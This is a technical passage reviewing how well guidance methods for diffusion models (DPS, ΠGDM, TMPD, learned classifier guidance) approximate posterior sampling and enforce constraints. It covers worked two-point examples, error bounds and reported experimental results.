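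The last row has the opposite problem, since the gradient vanishes even though the misfit is as large as it can be. The factor 1 − x̂₀² is the variance of the candidates, and it is nearly zero once the state has almost settled on −1, so a small change in x hardly moves the estimate.

For any data, the exact push has the same form as for a constraint, with y in place of C, and the plug-in push resembles it:

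- exact: √ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) × (E[x₀ | xₜ, y] − E[x₀ | xₜ])
- plug-in: √ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) × Cov(x₀ | xₜ) × (gradient of log p(y | x₀), taken at x₀ = x̂₀)

In the last row of the table, reweighting the candidates by the measurement moves their average from −1 to about 0.76, because +1 fits so much better that its fit outweighs its tiny initial probability. The plug-in formula uses only the spread of the candidates and the slope of the likelihood at their mean, so it cannot account for a rare candidate that fits well.

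### Adding the spread back

Two forms of reconstruction guidance add the missing variance through the covariance Σ of the Gaussian around x̂₀. For a linear measurement, the push becomes

Jᵀ Aᵀ (σ²I + AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (y − A x̂₀)

where J is again the matrix of derivatives of the clean-sample estimate. DPS is the case Σ = 0. Pseudoinverse-guided diffusion (ΠGDM), which Jiaming Song and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a multiple of the identity matrix that depends only on the noise level. For data with variance 1, this multiple is 1−ᾱ. Boys, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2023), in *Tweedie Moment Projected Diffusions for Inverse Problems*, compute the true covariance of the candidates from the model's score. Their method, TMPD, therefore uses the Gaussian closest to the real distribution of candidates in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

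The correction works well early in denoising. At ᾱ = 0.01 and x = 0 in the two-point example, ΠGDM gives a push of 0.093 and TMPD gives 0.092, compared with the exact 0.10. But at ᾱ = 0.9 and x = −0.95, both give about 0.00001 or less, because the push still contains the factor J and the extra variance in the denominator can only make the push smaller.

Boys and colleagues prove that TMPD is exact when the data are Gaussian. For other data, they write the density as a Gaussian multiplied by a factor between 1/M and M, and let L be the largest slope of the factor's logarithm. Their bound on the output error goes to zero as M approaches 1 and L approaches 0. Isolated points have no such density, so the theorem does not cover the two-point example. They say that TMPD, ΠGDM and DPS should, without further justification, be considered only guidance methods, which steer paths towards regions where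 y is more likely, and not posterior samplers.

They tested the three methods on a mixture of 25 Gaussians, for which they could compute the correct posterior. They measured the sliced Wasserstein distance between 1,000 generated samples and 1,000 samples from that posterior. With 80 dimensions and one measurement, this distance was 1.5 to 2.7 for TMPD, 1.6 to 3.2 for ΠGDM and 5.1 to 6.9 for DPS, depending on the measurement noise. With 800 dimensions and four measurements, the distances were much smaller, and ΠGDM did at least as well as TMPD.

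TMPD takes a lot of computation on images because J is large. For filling in missing pixels and increasing resolution, Boys and colleagues replace the diagonal of J with the row sums of J, which take only one backward pass to compute. The sampler then runs about 1.5 times slower than DPS.

### How often two-point paths fail

A single bad push does not prove that the finished samples are wrong, since an oversized early push might keep paths away from the states where the later push vanishes. For two-point data, the final result has a closed form, because the DPS and TMPD pushes depend on the state only through h, apart from a factor that they share with the exact push. Let L(h) be the approximate likelihood whose log-gradient is the push, and let h̄ be the share of the data at +1. With a perfect score and continuous time, the chance of ending at −1 is

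∫ L(h)⁻² dh from h̄ to 1, divided by ∫ L(h)⁻² dh from 0 to 1

Without guidance, h is a martingale, meaning that its expected value never changes. Guidance adds a drift to h, but the integral of L⁻², taken as a function of h, is still a martingale. If L(h) = h, which is exact guidance towards +1, the lower integral is infinite, so the chance of failure is zero.

The table gives the share of paths that end at −1 when y = +1 and σ² = 0.1. The correct share is below 0.001% in every row.

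| Share of data at +1 | DPS with the Gaussian weight | TMPD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.001% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 19% |
| 1% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 96% |

When the two values are equally common, DPS almost never fails. Its oversized early pushes move every path to the correct side before the later pushes fade. TMPD is more accurate in the early steps but fails more often, because its early pushes are smaller and its later pushes also fade.

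When the acceptable value is rare, the estimate starts close to the unacceptable one. With 1% of the data at +1, x̂₀ begins at −0.98 and the variance of the candidates is only 0.04. The first plug-in push is therefore too weak, at about 40% of the exact push. Multiplying the DPS push by five compensates for this and cuts failures from 46% to 1.9%, which makes a large step size attractive even though no likelihood justifies it.

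### Computing the true posterior from stored samples

For richer data, Burns and Fridovich-Keil found a way to compute what the distribution should be at every noise level. They replace the data distribution with N stored samples x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾. Adding noise to a stored sample turns it into a Gaussian centred at √ᾱ x⁽ⁱ⁾ with variance 1−ᾱ in every coordinate. The correct distribution of noisy states given y is then a weighted sum of these Gaussians:

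pₜ(x | y) = Σᵢ vᵢ N(x; √ᾱ x⁽ⁱ⁾, (1−ᾱ)I)

The weight vᵢ is the likelihood of y under stored sample i, divided by the sum of these likelihoods over all N samples. Computing the weights requires applying A once to each stored sample, so the method works for nonlinear measurements. It draws samples at any positive noise level without running a denoising process.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and also depends on the noise level. At moderate noise the Gaussians overlap and a small collection gives a good approximation, but as the noise approaches zero they narrow to spikes at the stored samples. Burns and Fridovich-Keil therefore use the method to check other samplers at intermediate noise levels rather than to generate new data. They give no rule for how large an N a given problem needs. Their experiments use distributions simple enough to plot on a grid. With photographs, matching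 a detailed measurement could require a very large number of stored images.

They compared the result with ΠGDM, TMPD and two versions of DPS, one with the theoretical weight and the other with a tuned ζ. All four samplers used the true score of the noisy data. In the first three test problems, the data had several clusters, the measurement was linear, and the noise was low enough for y to single out one cluster. These problems therefore had neither nonlinear measurements nor posteriors with several peaks, the two difficulties previously offered as an explanation for the failures of such samplers.

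ΠGDM and TMPD still produced samples from clusters that did not fit the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to an overestimate of the posterior's spread at intermediate noise levels. Some paths drift far from the noisy versions of acceptable samples. There, the base score dominates and generation continues almost unguided. TMPD's 2.8% failure rate on evenly split two-point data is a minimal example of the same failure.

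DPS had approximately the right mean near the end of sampling, but the wrong mean at intermediate noise levels and the wrong variance throughout. Its paths also passed through regions of low probability under both the data distribution and the posterior. This need not cause further problems with the true score, but a learned score is trained little in such regions and may be unreliable there.

In six further problems with nonlinear measurements, DPS with the theoretical weight either missed peaks of the posterior or sampled from clusters that the measurement ruled out. Tuning ζ corrected some of these errors, for example by restoring the balance between two peaks. In a problem where only one of the possible values fitted the measurement, DPS still produced other values with both the theoretical and the tuned weight. Setting ζ too high sometimes collapsed all samples onto one peak, which in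 some cases was not part of the true posterior.

### Step sizes compared with the exact score

The correct push is also available for real image models in one special case. Bellchambers (2025), in *Exploiting the Exact Denoising Posterior Score in Training-Free Guidance of Diffusion Models*, considers pure denoising, where A is the identity and y is the clean image plus noise of standard deviation σ_y. He writes the noisy state as xₜ = x₀ + σₜ n, where n is standard Gaussian noise, which is the usual recipe after rescaling. Then xₜ and y are two independent noisy copies of the same image, and averaging them with weights inversely proportional to their variances gives a single, cleaner copy:

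x̃ = σ̃² (y/σ_y² + xₜ/σₜ²), where 1/σ̃² = 1/σ_y² + 1/σₜ²

The exact score of the guided process follows from the base model's score at this cleaner copy:

∇log pₜ(xₜ | y) = (σ̃²/σₜ²) ∇log p_σ̃(x̃) − (xₜ − y)/(σ_y² + σₜ²)

Subtracting the base score at xₜ leaves the exact guidance push. The network receives x̃ at noise level σ̃, which is the kind of input it was trained on, so the result should be about as reliable as the model itself. When σₜ is much larger than σ_y, x̃ is almost equal to y and barely changes from step to step. The second term then dominates, and the guided score is close to a pull towards y that weakens as the noise level rises.

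Compared with this exact score, the DPS step sizes were far too large for most of the steps. DPS divides by the misfit, which tends to be greater at high noise, but this doesn't reduce the early steps enough. Bellchambers then chose the step size at each noise level that brought DPS closest to the exact score on a denoising task, and reused these step sizes for related problems. The resulting method, DPS-w, was competitive with the best existing methods at restoring randomly missing pixels and increasing resolution, and worked with fewer steps than DPS.

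These step sizes are not exact for any of the related problems. Even for missing pixels, the exact formula requires a model trained with different noise levels for different pixels, and standard models are not trained this way. A better step size also changes only the length of the push, not its direction. In the last row of the two-point table, DPS would need a step about 1.5 million times larger.

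*Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) avoids the plug-in likelihood for linear problems. Its sampler splits the image into the singular directions of A. In directions where the measurement is accurate enough, it inserts a noisy version of the observation, adjusted to match the distribution that the noising process would produce. In the other directions, it relies mainly on the base model. It had the best result on at least three of four metrics in most of the tasks tested.

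### The case that DPS is an optimiser

*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that DPS gets good results despite its inaccurate push because it acts as an optimiser. On this account, each step moves towards the single most probable next state given the measurement, instead of drawing a state at random from the correct distribution.

Their evidence comes from restoring 512-by-512 photographs that had been reduced to one-eighth of their resolution in each direction. They used StableSR, a model trained for this task, to approximate the correct guided score. They compared its score with the score implied by DPS at four step sizes and with the base model's unguided score. If DPS approximated the guided score, its score should be closer to StableSR's than the unguided score is.

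The DPS score was almost always further from StableSR's score than the unguided score was. It was slightly closer only in the noisier half of the schedule with the smallest step size, which produced poor images. Larger step sizes increased the score error but improved the images, and a perceptual distance to the original photograph fell from 0.78 at the smallest step size to 0.41 at the largest. StableSR could be an unusual reference, so Xu and colleagues also trained a ControlNet, a different kind of network, for the same task. Its score was much closer to StableSR's than the unguided score was.

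A second test needs no reference model. It uses the fact that the score of any smooth probability density averages to zero over that density. At the first step, the average score over 1,000 samples had a magnitude of 0.40 for the base model and 5.86 for DPS at its best-performing step size. The base model's value is a baseline for how far an ordinary network's average falls from zero, and the DPS value was about 15 times as large.

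Xu and colleagues also generated 50 restorations of the same image and found that DPS varied far less than StableSR, as expected from an optimiser. The paper reports a pixel standard deviation of 0.0453 for DPS and 0.3939 for StableSR, but the size of the difference is uncertain because another table gives the same 0.3939 as StableSR's average score. One of the two entries may be a copying error. The example images still show visibly more variation from StableSR.

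If DPS is an optimiser, more optimisation at each noise level should improve it. Xu and colleagues built a version that takes several gradient steps at each level. After each step, it moves the state back onto a sphere centred on the base model's predicted mean, whose radius is the distance at which nearly all random draws lie in high dimensions. The Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 58.5 with DPS to 44.4 in about the same total running time, and to 39.6 in about three times the running time.

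Roughly half of the gain at equal running time could come from keeping the state where the network works well rather than from optimisation, since an earlier method that uses the sphere but takes a single gradient step reached 51.2. The score measurements are stronger evidence that DPS is not sampling from the posterior. They do not show that it finds the most probable image, because a badly weighted sampler could also have a large score error and little variety.

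Boys and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the tuned push approximates a likelihood. They ran DPS with the usual noising process and with one that adds noise without shrinking the sample. The two processes are equivalent after rescaling, so exact guidance would give the same distribution with either. When increasing resolution fourfold with measurement noise of 0.05, DPS had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 29.3 with the usual process and 105.9 with the other. Their faster version of TMPD scored 32.7 and 32.1, respectively.

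### Good samples from the wrong distribution

A sampler can produce realistic images that fit the measurement and still get their relative frequencies badly wrong. The base model moves each path onto the data in the final low-noise steps, whatever happened before. In the two-point example, every path ends at exactly −1 or +1, even if all the early pushes were wrong. Realism is therefore weak evidence that the guidance was correct, and a good fit to y does not show how often each fitting sample should appear.

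A small change to the example separates these properties completely. Suppose 80% of the data are at +1 and 20% at −1, and the measurement is the square of x₀, again with noise variance 0.1. Both values square to 1, so a reading of y = 1 gives no information about which is correct. The exact push is therefore zero everywhere, and 20% of the samples should be −1.

Plug-in guidance squares the average instead. At the start the average is 0.6, and its square, 0.36, does not match the reading of 1. Guidance reduces this misfit by pushing the average towards the nearer end, +1. By the integral formula, only about 0.05% of samples end at −1. Every finished sample is a genuine data point and fits the measurement perfectly, but the less common value is almost entirely lost.

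Standard image metrics would not reveal this kind of error, because they do not compare the variety of restorations for a single measurement with the variety that the measurement allows. Peak signal-to-noise ratio and perceptual distance compare each restoration with its original photograph, and the Fréchet Inception Distance pools restorations of many photographs.

Some metrics give a wrong distribution a better score than the correct one. A perfect posterior sampler has twice the mean squared error of the posterior average, because the original and the restoration are independent draws from the same posterior. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 3 decibels lower. A sampler that produces nearly the same image each time, close to the posterior average, can score better than a correct one, so a developer who tunes ζ on such a metric may choose a value that produces too little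 variety.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that the intermediate distributions were often inaccurate even when the finished samples were good. This affects any method that uses the intermediate states, such as some detectors of unusual inputs. They also describe how the wrong frequencies could do harm in medicine. A sampler might turn magnetic resonance measurements of a tumour into a tumour-free image, and a doctor would struggle to notice the mistake because the scanner records Fourier coefficients, which are hard to compare with a picture by eye.

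## Error in learned constraint estimates and its effect on guarantees

Plug-in guidance is inaccurate even with a perfect base model, because it scores the average of the candidates. Training a network to estimate the constraint probability h removes this error. The estimate approaches h with enough labelled samples and a large enough network, but some estimation error always remains. This error can matter more than one would expect from the training loss, because the sampler follows the gradient of the estimate's logarithm.

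### Why a good estimate of h can have a bad gradient

A small error in a function can have a steep slope. Suppose a network trained on the two-point example at ᾱ = 0.5 outputs h(x) · (1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)). This estimate is always within 1% of h(x). But the sine wave completes a full cycle every 0.006 units, so it adds an error of up to 10 to the push, in alternating directions, while the exact push at x = 0 is only 1.4.

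Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove that for almost any data and constraint, estimated probabilities can approach the true ones while the error in the resulting push does not shrink. They construct such estimates by multiplying the true probability by 1 + δ sin(n x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate, and letting n grow while δ shrinks. They measure the error of the estimate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated label probabilities, which standard cross-entropy training reduces. In a 50-dimensional test with δ = 1/n, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the divergence from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the push stayed at about 0.34. With δ = 1/√n, the divergence also fell, but the push error rose from about 4 to about 300.

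This result applies to the push, not the finished samples. A noisy path crosses many ripples, which push it in alternating directions, so much of the error can cancel if the steps are far shorter than the ripples. With longer steps, each evaluation lands at an arbitrary point on a ripple, and the error acts like extra noise.

Training also does little to correct an estimate that levels off where the true h is nearly zero, even though a flat estimate provides no guidance there. Levelling off at 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to the squared-error loss, or about 0.001 to the cross-entropy.

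Jaiswal and Farooque compared a learned push for the digit 3 with a reference computed by running the base model many times from the same noisy states. From step 400 upward, the average cosine between the two was 0.47 to 0.54. Random directions would give about zero, so the network had learned something useful. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and at that angle even a push of the ideal length differs from the reference by 87% of the reference's length. Some of the disagreement comes from the reference, which is an average over a limited number of runs.

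### How smoothness limits the gradient error

A ripple of height δ and frequency n has a slope of up to nδ and a curvature of up to n²δ. If the curvature cannot exceed M, n is at most √(M/δ) and the squared slope is at most Mδ. A small error in h therefore implies a small error in the gradient. The divergence is proportional to δ², so the squared gradient error shrinks with the square root of the divergence.

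Sahu and colleagues prove a general version for bounded data. They assume that the logarithm of the estimate obeys limits on slope and curvature that the true h also obeys. If the divergence is at most ε², then

E‖push error‖² ≤ C ε (d + logarithmic terms) / ((1−ᾱ) h̄)

where C is a constant, d is the number of dimensions and h̄ is the share of acceptable data. They also construct a case in which the squared error really is proportional to ε, so no general proof can improve this rate. Cutting the typical push error tenfold can therefore require a 10,000-fold reduction in the divergence.

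The factor 1/h̄ arises because training averages the error over all noisy samples, whereas a guided sampler visits each state h/h̄ times as often as an unguided one. If 1% of the data meet the constraint, a state can be up to 100 times as common in guided sampling as in training.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep networks may not satisfy all the smoothness conditions. They tested the effect of smoothness with two handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, one using smooth functions and the other using functions with kinks. The two had similar accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy (0.401 and 0.402). The smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and curvature, and an independent classifier recognised the requested digit more often in images guided by the smooth classifier. This is only one pair of networks, but it shows that two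 classifiers can score almost the same on the usual training metrics and still differ in how well they guide image generation.

### Learning h and its gradient from model runs

Guo and colleagues train on paths from the base model. They run the model unguided, record each path Yₜ, and label it 1 if the finished sample lies in C and 0 otherwise. A network ℓ then minimises the martingale loss:

E ∫ (ℓ(t, Yₜ) − label)² dt

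The best prediction at each state is h, the average label of the paths that pass through it. The name comes from h being a martingale along unguided paths. All the training paths are unguided, so the training data stay fixed as the network improves.

Their second method adds a separate network for ∇h. Over a short time Δ, the random part of the change in h is ∇h times the random movement of the state. Multiplying the two changes and dividing by the variance of the movement gives ∇h on average. The second network therefore learns to predict

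(ĥ(t+Δ, Yₜ₊Δ) − ĥ(t, Yₜ)) · (Yₜ₊Δ − Yₜ) / (g²Δ)

where ĥ is the first network's estimate and g² is the rate at which the sampler adds noise, written β earlier. Guo and colleagues call this the covariation loss. The push is the second network's output divided by ĥ. For a Gaussian step, the average of this expression is the gradient of ĥ averaged over the places where the step could land, so ripples much shorter than the step cancel. The division by a possibly tiny ĥ remains.

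In tests where the correct distribution was known, the second method was more accurate. For a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, restricted to values above 3, the largest gap between the generated and correct cumulative distributions was 0.069 with the martingale loss alone and 0.044 with both losses. The correct distribution has nothing below 3, so at most about 7% and 4% of generated samples violated the constraint. In a two-dimensional test, the Wasserstein distance to the correct distribution fell from 0.345 to 0.077.

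When Guo and colleagues guided samples from an exponential distribution towards values above 1, about 9% still fell below 1, compared with 63% of unguided samples. They present this softness as an advantage for realistic simulation, but under a hard constraint it is a failure rate of about 9%.

They also generated 64-day price histories for four US stocks, with the constraint that Tesla's log return over the last ten days was below −5%. To judge the results, they compared portfolio returns over the last five days with those from base-model paths that met the constraint.

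| Equal-weight portfolio | Guidance weight | Mean return | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model paths that meet the constraint | none | −2.2% | −8.7% |
| Martingale loss only | 1 | −0.0% | −7.2% |
| Martingale loss only | 5 | −1.3% | −9.4% |
| Both losses | 1 | −0.4% | −7.6% |
| Both losses | 2 | −1.1% | −8.5% |
| Both losses | 5 | −3.4% | −11.5% |

Exact guidance would match the first row at a weight of one. The learned guidance was too weak at that weight. Increasing the weight improved the mean and the tail by different amounts, so no single weight matched both the first row's mean and its tail.

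### Separating model error from guidance error

Guo and colleagues also bound the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Their two lemmas together give

TV(guided output, acceptable data) ≤ 3/(2h̄) · TV(base output, data) + η g_max √T / 2

Here η is the largest push error at any state, T is the duration of sampling and g_max is the largest value of g. (The final theorem in the paper leaves out g_max, although the lemma behind it includes it.)

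The first term is the base model's error, magnified by conditioning on a rare set. If 1% of the data meet the constraint, this error is multiplied by 150, so the bound is uninformative once the base model is more than 0.7% away from the data. However poor the base model is, its output conditioned on C lies in C, so the first term does not contribute to violations and only the second limits the violation rate.

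Bounding the second term requires an error bound at every state, but training controls only the average error over unguided paths. Guo and colleagues conjecture that a sufficiently rich network will also satisfy the bound at every state. This is a strong assumption for constraints that unguided samples rarely satisfy, because the guided sampler then mostly visits states that the training paths seldom reached.

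### The constraint probability under the data and under the model

The two ways of producing training pairs lead to different versions of h. Adding noise to labelled data, as Jaiswal and Farooque do, teaches the network the probability that a noisy state came from an acceptable data point. Running the base model teaches it the probability that this model will finish in C. The two agree if the model's reverse process matches the true one. Otherwise, under regularity conditions, Jaiswal and Farooque show that the difference at a state x is

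h_data(x) − h_model(x) = E ∫ β (score error) · ∇h_data dt

averaged over the model's runs from x. A score error therefore matters only to the extent that it points along the gradient of h.

Satisfying the constraint with certainty requires h_model, which takes more computation to learn than the other version. In one of Jaiswal and Farooque's comparisons, obtaining 5,000 independent outcomes took five million evaluations of the base model, whereas adding noise to labelled data took none.

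The number of sampling steps also changes h_model. For the red-pixel constraint on CIFAR-10, the unguided model satisfied the constraint 31.5% of the time with 1,000 steps and 46.0% with 100 steps. The network had learned h_data, and with 1,000 steps its predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 0.051 on average, both on noisy data and on the model's own paths. With 100 steps, the error rose to 0.155 on the model's paths but was 0.049 on noisy data.

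Guidance with 100 steps still satisfied the constraint 99.5% of the time at weight two. This may be because the push depends only on the slope of log h, which stays correct if the estimate of h is wrong by the same factor everywhere at a given noise level.

### How push errors add up to violations

To turn push errors into a violation rate, compare the actual guided process with an ideal one that starts from the same noise and uses the exact push for the base model. The ideal process always ends in C. Let e be the difference between the two pushes. Girsanov's theorem, which compares random processes that have the same noise but different drifts, gives the divergence between their paths:

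KL(ideal ‖ actual) = ½ E ∫ ‖drift error‖²/β dt = ½ E ∫ β ‖e‖² dt

The drift error is βe, and the average runs over ideal paths. Because β dt equals the change in log ᾱ, the result depends on the noise levels covered, not on how time is parameterized. On the usual schedule, log ᾱ changes by about 10, so a constant push error of length η produces a divergence of about 5η².

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). The ideal process never violates the constraint, so the actual violation rate has the same bound. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.001 this way requires a KL divergence of at most 0.000002.

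A sharper bound follows from the ideal process's certain success. Sorting outcomes into "in C" and "not in C" cannot increase the divergence. If the actual process fails with probability v, the divergence between the sorted outcomes is −log(1−v), so

v ≤ 1 − exp(−KL)

| Violation rate to guarantee | Largest divergence, Pinsker | Largest divergence, sharper bound | Largest constant push error, sharper bound |
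|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 0.0010 | 0.014 |

Without guidance, the divergence is almost exactly log(1/h̄), and the sharper bound gives the correct violation rate, 1 − h̄.

Even the sharper bound requires very accurate pushes. The learned push for the digit 3 had an average length of 2.3 at step 100, so an error of 0.014 is about 0.6% of that length. The requirement on the classifier is even stricter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose a quarter of the data meet the constraint, the constant in the theorem of Sahu and colleagues is 1, and the logarithmic terms are zero. Guaranteeing a violation rate of 0.1% would then require a classifier divergence of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which no practical training run could verify.

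These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The divergence includes every push error, even errors that only move a sample around inside C, errors that cancel out along the path, and early errors that later pushes undo. Jaiswal and Farooque tested a stricter red-pixel constraint that only 1.7% of unguided samples met, and guidance at weight two raised that share to between 95.5% and 99.0%.

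### When later steps correct early errors

Errors in early denoising steps act like a wrong starting point for the later ones. If the guidance at every later step is exact and the constraint set C can still be reached, the trajectory still ends in C, and the early errors change only how often each acceptable sample occurs.

Correction becomes harder as the path drifts into unfavourable states. From a state with constraint probability h, the remaining exact pushes satisfy

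½ E ∫ β ‖∇log h‖² dt = log(1/h)

because conditioning a process on an event of probability h creates a divergence of log(1/h). The total is 0.7 from a state with h = 0.5 and 6.9 from one with h = 0.001. A learned estimate is also likely to be least accurate in the second state, since few successful training paths pass through it. An early error can therefore lead to a late one.

Guo and colleagues prove that early errors shrink when the noisy data densities and h are both strongly log-concave, which means that their logarithms curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Two paths driven by the same noise then converge exponentially, and the resulting bound on the Wasserstein distance has no explicit factor of 1/h̄. But a strongly log-concave density has a single peak, so the theorem does not cover data with separate clusters. In such data, nearby paths can diverge towards different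 clusters, and a small early error can determine which one the sample ends up in.

The condition on h also excludes constraints such as "greater than 3", which Guo and colleagues use in their own experiment. For this constraint, h approaches 1 at large values, so its logarithm flattens. The proof appears to require only ordinary log-concavity of h when the data densities are strongly log-concave, which would cover this case.

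### Why a bounded push cannot guarantee a hard constraint

Suppose that a sampler adds noise throughout and uses a push u whose length never exceeds K. By Girsanov's theorem, guidance multiplies the probability of each path by

exp(∫ √β u · dw − ½ ∫ β ‖u‖² dt)

The exponent is finite, so this factor is never zero. Guidance can therefore make a path extremely unlikely but cannot rule it out. Any set of outcomes with positive probability under the base model, including the unacceptable samples, still has positive probability under guidance.

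The same kind of argument gives a minimum violation rate. Let p be the base model's violation rate and κ = ½K² ∫ β dt. Then

violation rate ≥ exp(−(κ + log 2)/p)

For p = 0.5 and the usual schedule, a limit of K = 0.5 leaves a violation rate of at least 2%. With K = 5, the minimum is about 10⁻¹¹⁰, though the actual rate may be far higher. The result rules out a guarantee of zero violations, but the violation rate could still be very low.

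Exact guidance is not subject to this limit because the drift it adds is unbounded. A path at distance r outside C with time s left needs a drift of about r/s to reach C, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. The average effort is still modest, since the integral above is only 4.6 for a constraint probability of 1%.

Ordinary classifiers produce bounded guidance. If a network computes f(x) and converts it to a probability ĥ with a sigmoid, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − ĥ)∇f, which is never longer than ∇f. Classifier guidance therefore cannot enforce a hard constraint with certainty when the slope of f is bounded.

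The restriction is stronger for real samplers because they take finite steps. Each noisy step adds Gaussian noise, whose density is positive everywhere, so no finite shift can make any region unreachable. The last step usually adds no noise, so a method that changes it can enforce the constraint, for example by projecting the result onto C.

Experiments cannot establish certainty either. All 2,000 samples on the eight-Gaussian mixture satisfied the constraint, but at 95% confidence this rules out only violation rates above about 0.15%.

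### Deterministic samplers

A deterministic sampler adds no noise after the start, and the push enters its equation with weight β/2 instead of β. Girsanov's theorem no longer gives a useful bound, because the divergence between the path distributions of two different deterministic processes is generally infinite. Guo and colleagues' total variation bound therefore does not cover the deterministic sampler they used in the stock experiment.

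These samplers also face a limit when the total velocity, including guidance, is Lipschitz in the state, meaning that the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If L stays finite until the sampler stops, two paths never meet, and every possible final state traces back to exactly one starting point. If the unacceptable samples include a small ball, that ball traces back to a region of starting noise with positive volume. When sampling starts from Gaussian noise, it starts in this region with positive probability, so some samples violate the constraint.

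The argument fails if L grows without limit, which can happen in the exact equation as the noise approaches zero. It also fails if the method clips or projects states, since many starting points can then lead to the same output.

Under the same Lipschitz condition, it is possible to bound the error for a single starting point. A push error e(t) moves the final state by at most

∫ ½β ‖e(t)‖ exp(L · time left) dt

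If the exact path ends inside C by more than this distance, the actual path also ends inside C. Because of the exponential factor, early errors may do the most damage. The guarantee requires a bound on the push error along the path, which training does not provide.

### When no fast sampler exists

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that if one-way functions exist, then for some problems no amount of training can produce accurate guidance in a reasonable time. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, and much of cryptography depends on them.

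The proof encodes such a function f in the data. Each sample contains a random string of bits s in its first block of coordinates and f(s) in its second. Each coordinate in the second block is a Gaussian value restricted to an evenly spaced grid, and the corresponding bit of f(s) determines whether the grid shifts by half a spacing. At high noise, the shifted and unshifted grids look the same, so the score is simple. At lower noise, s can be read from the first block, so the score is again simple. A neural network of moderate size can approximate the score at every noise level, and unconditional sampling is fast.

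Now suppose that a measurement reveals the second block, f(s). A correct posterior sample must contain a string s that produces the measured value, so a fast posterior sampler would invert the one-way function, which is hard even though checking a given string is easy. Exact guidance has to steer the path towards the right s while there is still too much noise to tell which string the path is approaching.

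This rules out every polynomial-time algorithm, including guidance with a learned push. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling takes time exponential in the number of measurements, and rejection sampling is close to optimal in the worst case. Common constraints remain easy to enforce, since rejection sampling needs only about 100 runs on average when 1% of samples qualify.

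Gupta and colleagues note that people use approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results, and that explaining this requires assumptions about the data. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) gives one possible explanation. In a simpler version of the hard problem, an estimate within a distance of 1/3 of the true sample is enough to identify s, which leaves only sampling from a Gaussian. The difficulty may therefore lie only in finding the right region, and in practice a rough reconstruction by another method can sometimes find it.

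Sparse signals are a case where fast sampling is provably possible. Lee, Xu and Chi (2026), in *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, consider signals of n numbers, of which about k are non-zero, and m noisy linear measurements. At noise variance t, their sampler adds the push

Aᵀ(y − Ax) / (σ² + 2t)

to the base score. It applies the measurement directly to the noisy state x and allows for the noise by adding 2t to the measurement variance σ². This is not the exact push for the usual guided process. Instead, the sampler follows a different sequence of distributions that also ends at the posterior, taking small random steps as t decreases.

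Lee and colleagues prove that, with an accurate score and suitable measurements, the sampler recovers the signal in polynomial time from nearly the smallest possible number of measurements. If the signals follow the assumed sparse distribution, the sampler's output after a final denoising step is also close to the true posterior. Both guarantees weaken gradually as the score error grows. The bound on the number of steps is too large to be practical, since it contains the factor n⁶/(mk²), which is 5 × 10¹³ for n = 1,000, m = 200 and k = 10, but it shows that sampling from a posterior with many separate peaks need not take exponential time.

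## When to guide and how hard

Users have to choose a step size and a guidance window, which is the range of denoising steps in which guidance acts, when guidance is estimated, but not when it is exact.

### What rescaling the push removes

The standard sampler of Jaiswal and Farooque subtracts γ√(1−ᾱ) ∇log h from the base model's noise prediction, where γ is the guidance weight. Many methods first divide the gradient by its length, so every sample receives a push of length γ√(1−ᾱ), whatever its value of h. The released code for Spectral Guidance instead keeps the length within a narrow range.

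A rescaled push is longest at high noise, where the constraint signal is weakest. Jaiswal and Farooque recorded the average length of the push per unit of weight during classifier-guided generation of CIFAR-10 images.

| Step | 999 | 699 | 499 | 299 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ᾱ | 0.00004 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Standard push, enough red pixels | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Standard push, top half brighter | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
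| Rescaled push | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

At the first step, the rescaled push is 11 times as long as the standard push for red pixels and 7 times as long for brightness. For brightness, it is also far too long at the end, because nearly every guided image already satisfies the constraint by then.

Rescaling also erases the differences between samples at the same noise level. In the two-point example at ᾱ = 0.5, a path at x = −1 needs a push of 2.7, while a path at x = +1 needs only 0.16 because it will probably succeed anyway. If both receive the average of 1.4, the first gets about half of what it needs and the second gets about nine times what it needs. The gradient of h is equally steep at the two points, so the difference comes entirely from dividing by h.

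### Equal pushes with the same average

To measure how much these differences between samples matter, Jaiswal and Farooque set the length of every sample's push to the average at that step, without changing its direction. They then tried making the lengths proportional to 1/h while keeping the same average at each step. The table shows the range of satisfaction rates across three independently trained classifiers at weight two.

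| Constraint | Standard push | Equal push | Push weighted by 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough red pixels | 98.2–99.0% | 79.7–80.8% | 86.2–89.0% |
| Top half brighter | 98.5–99.7% | 81.2–82.7% | 91.6–94.5% |

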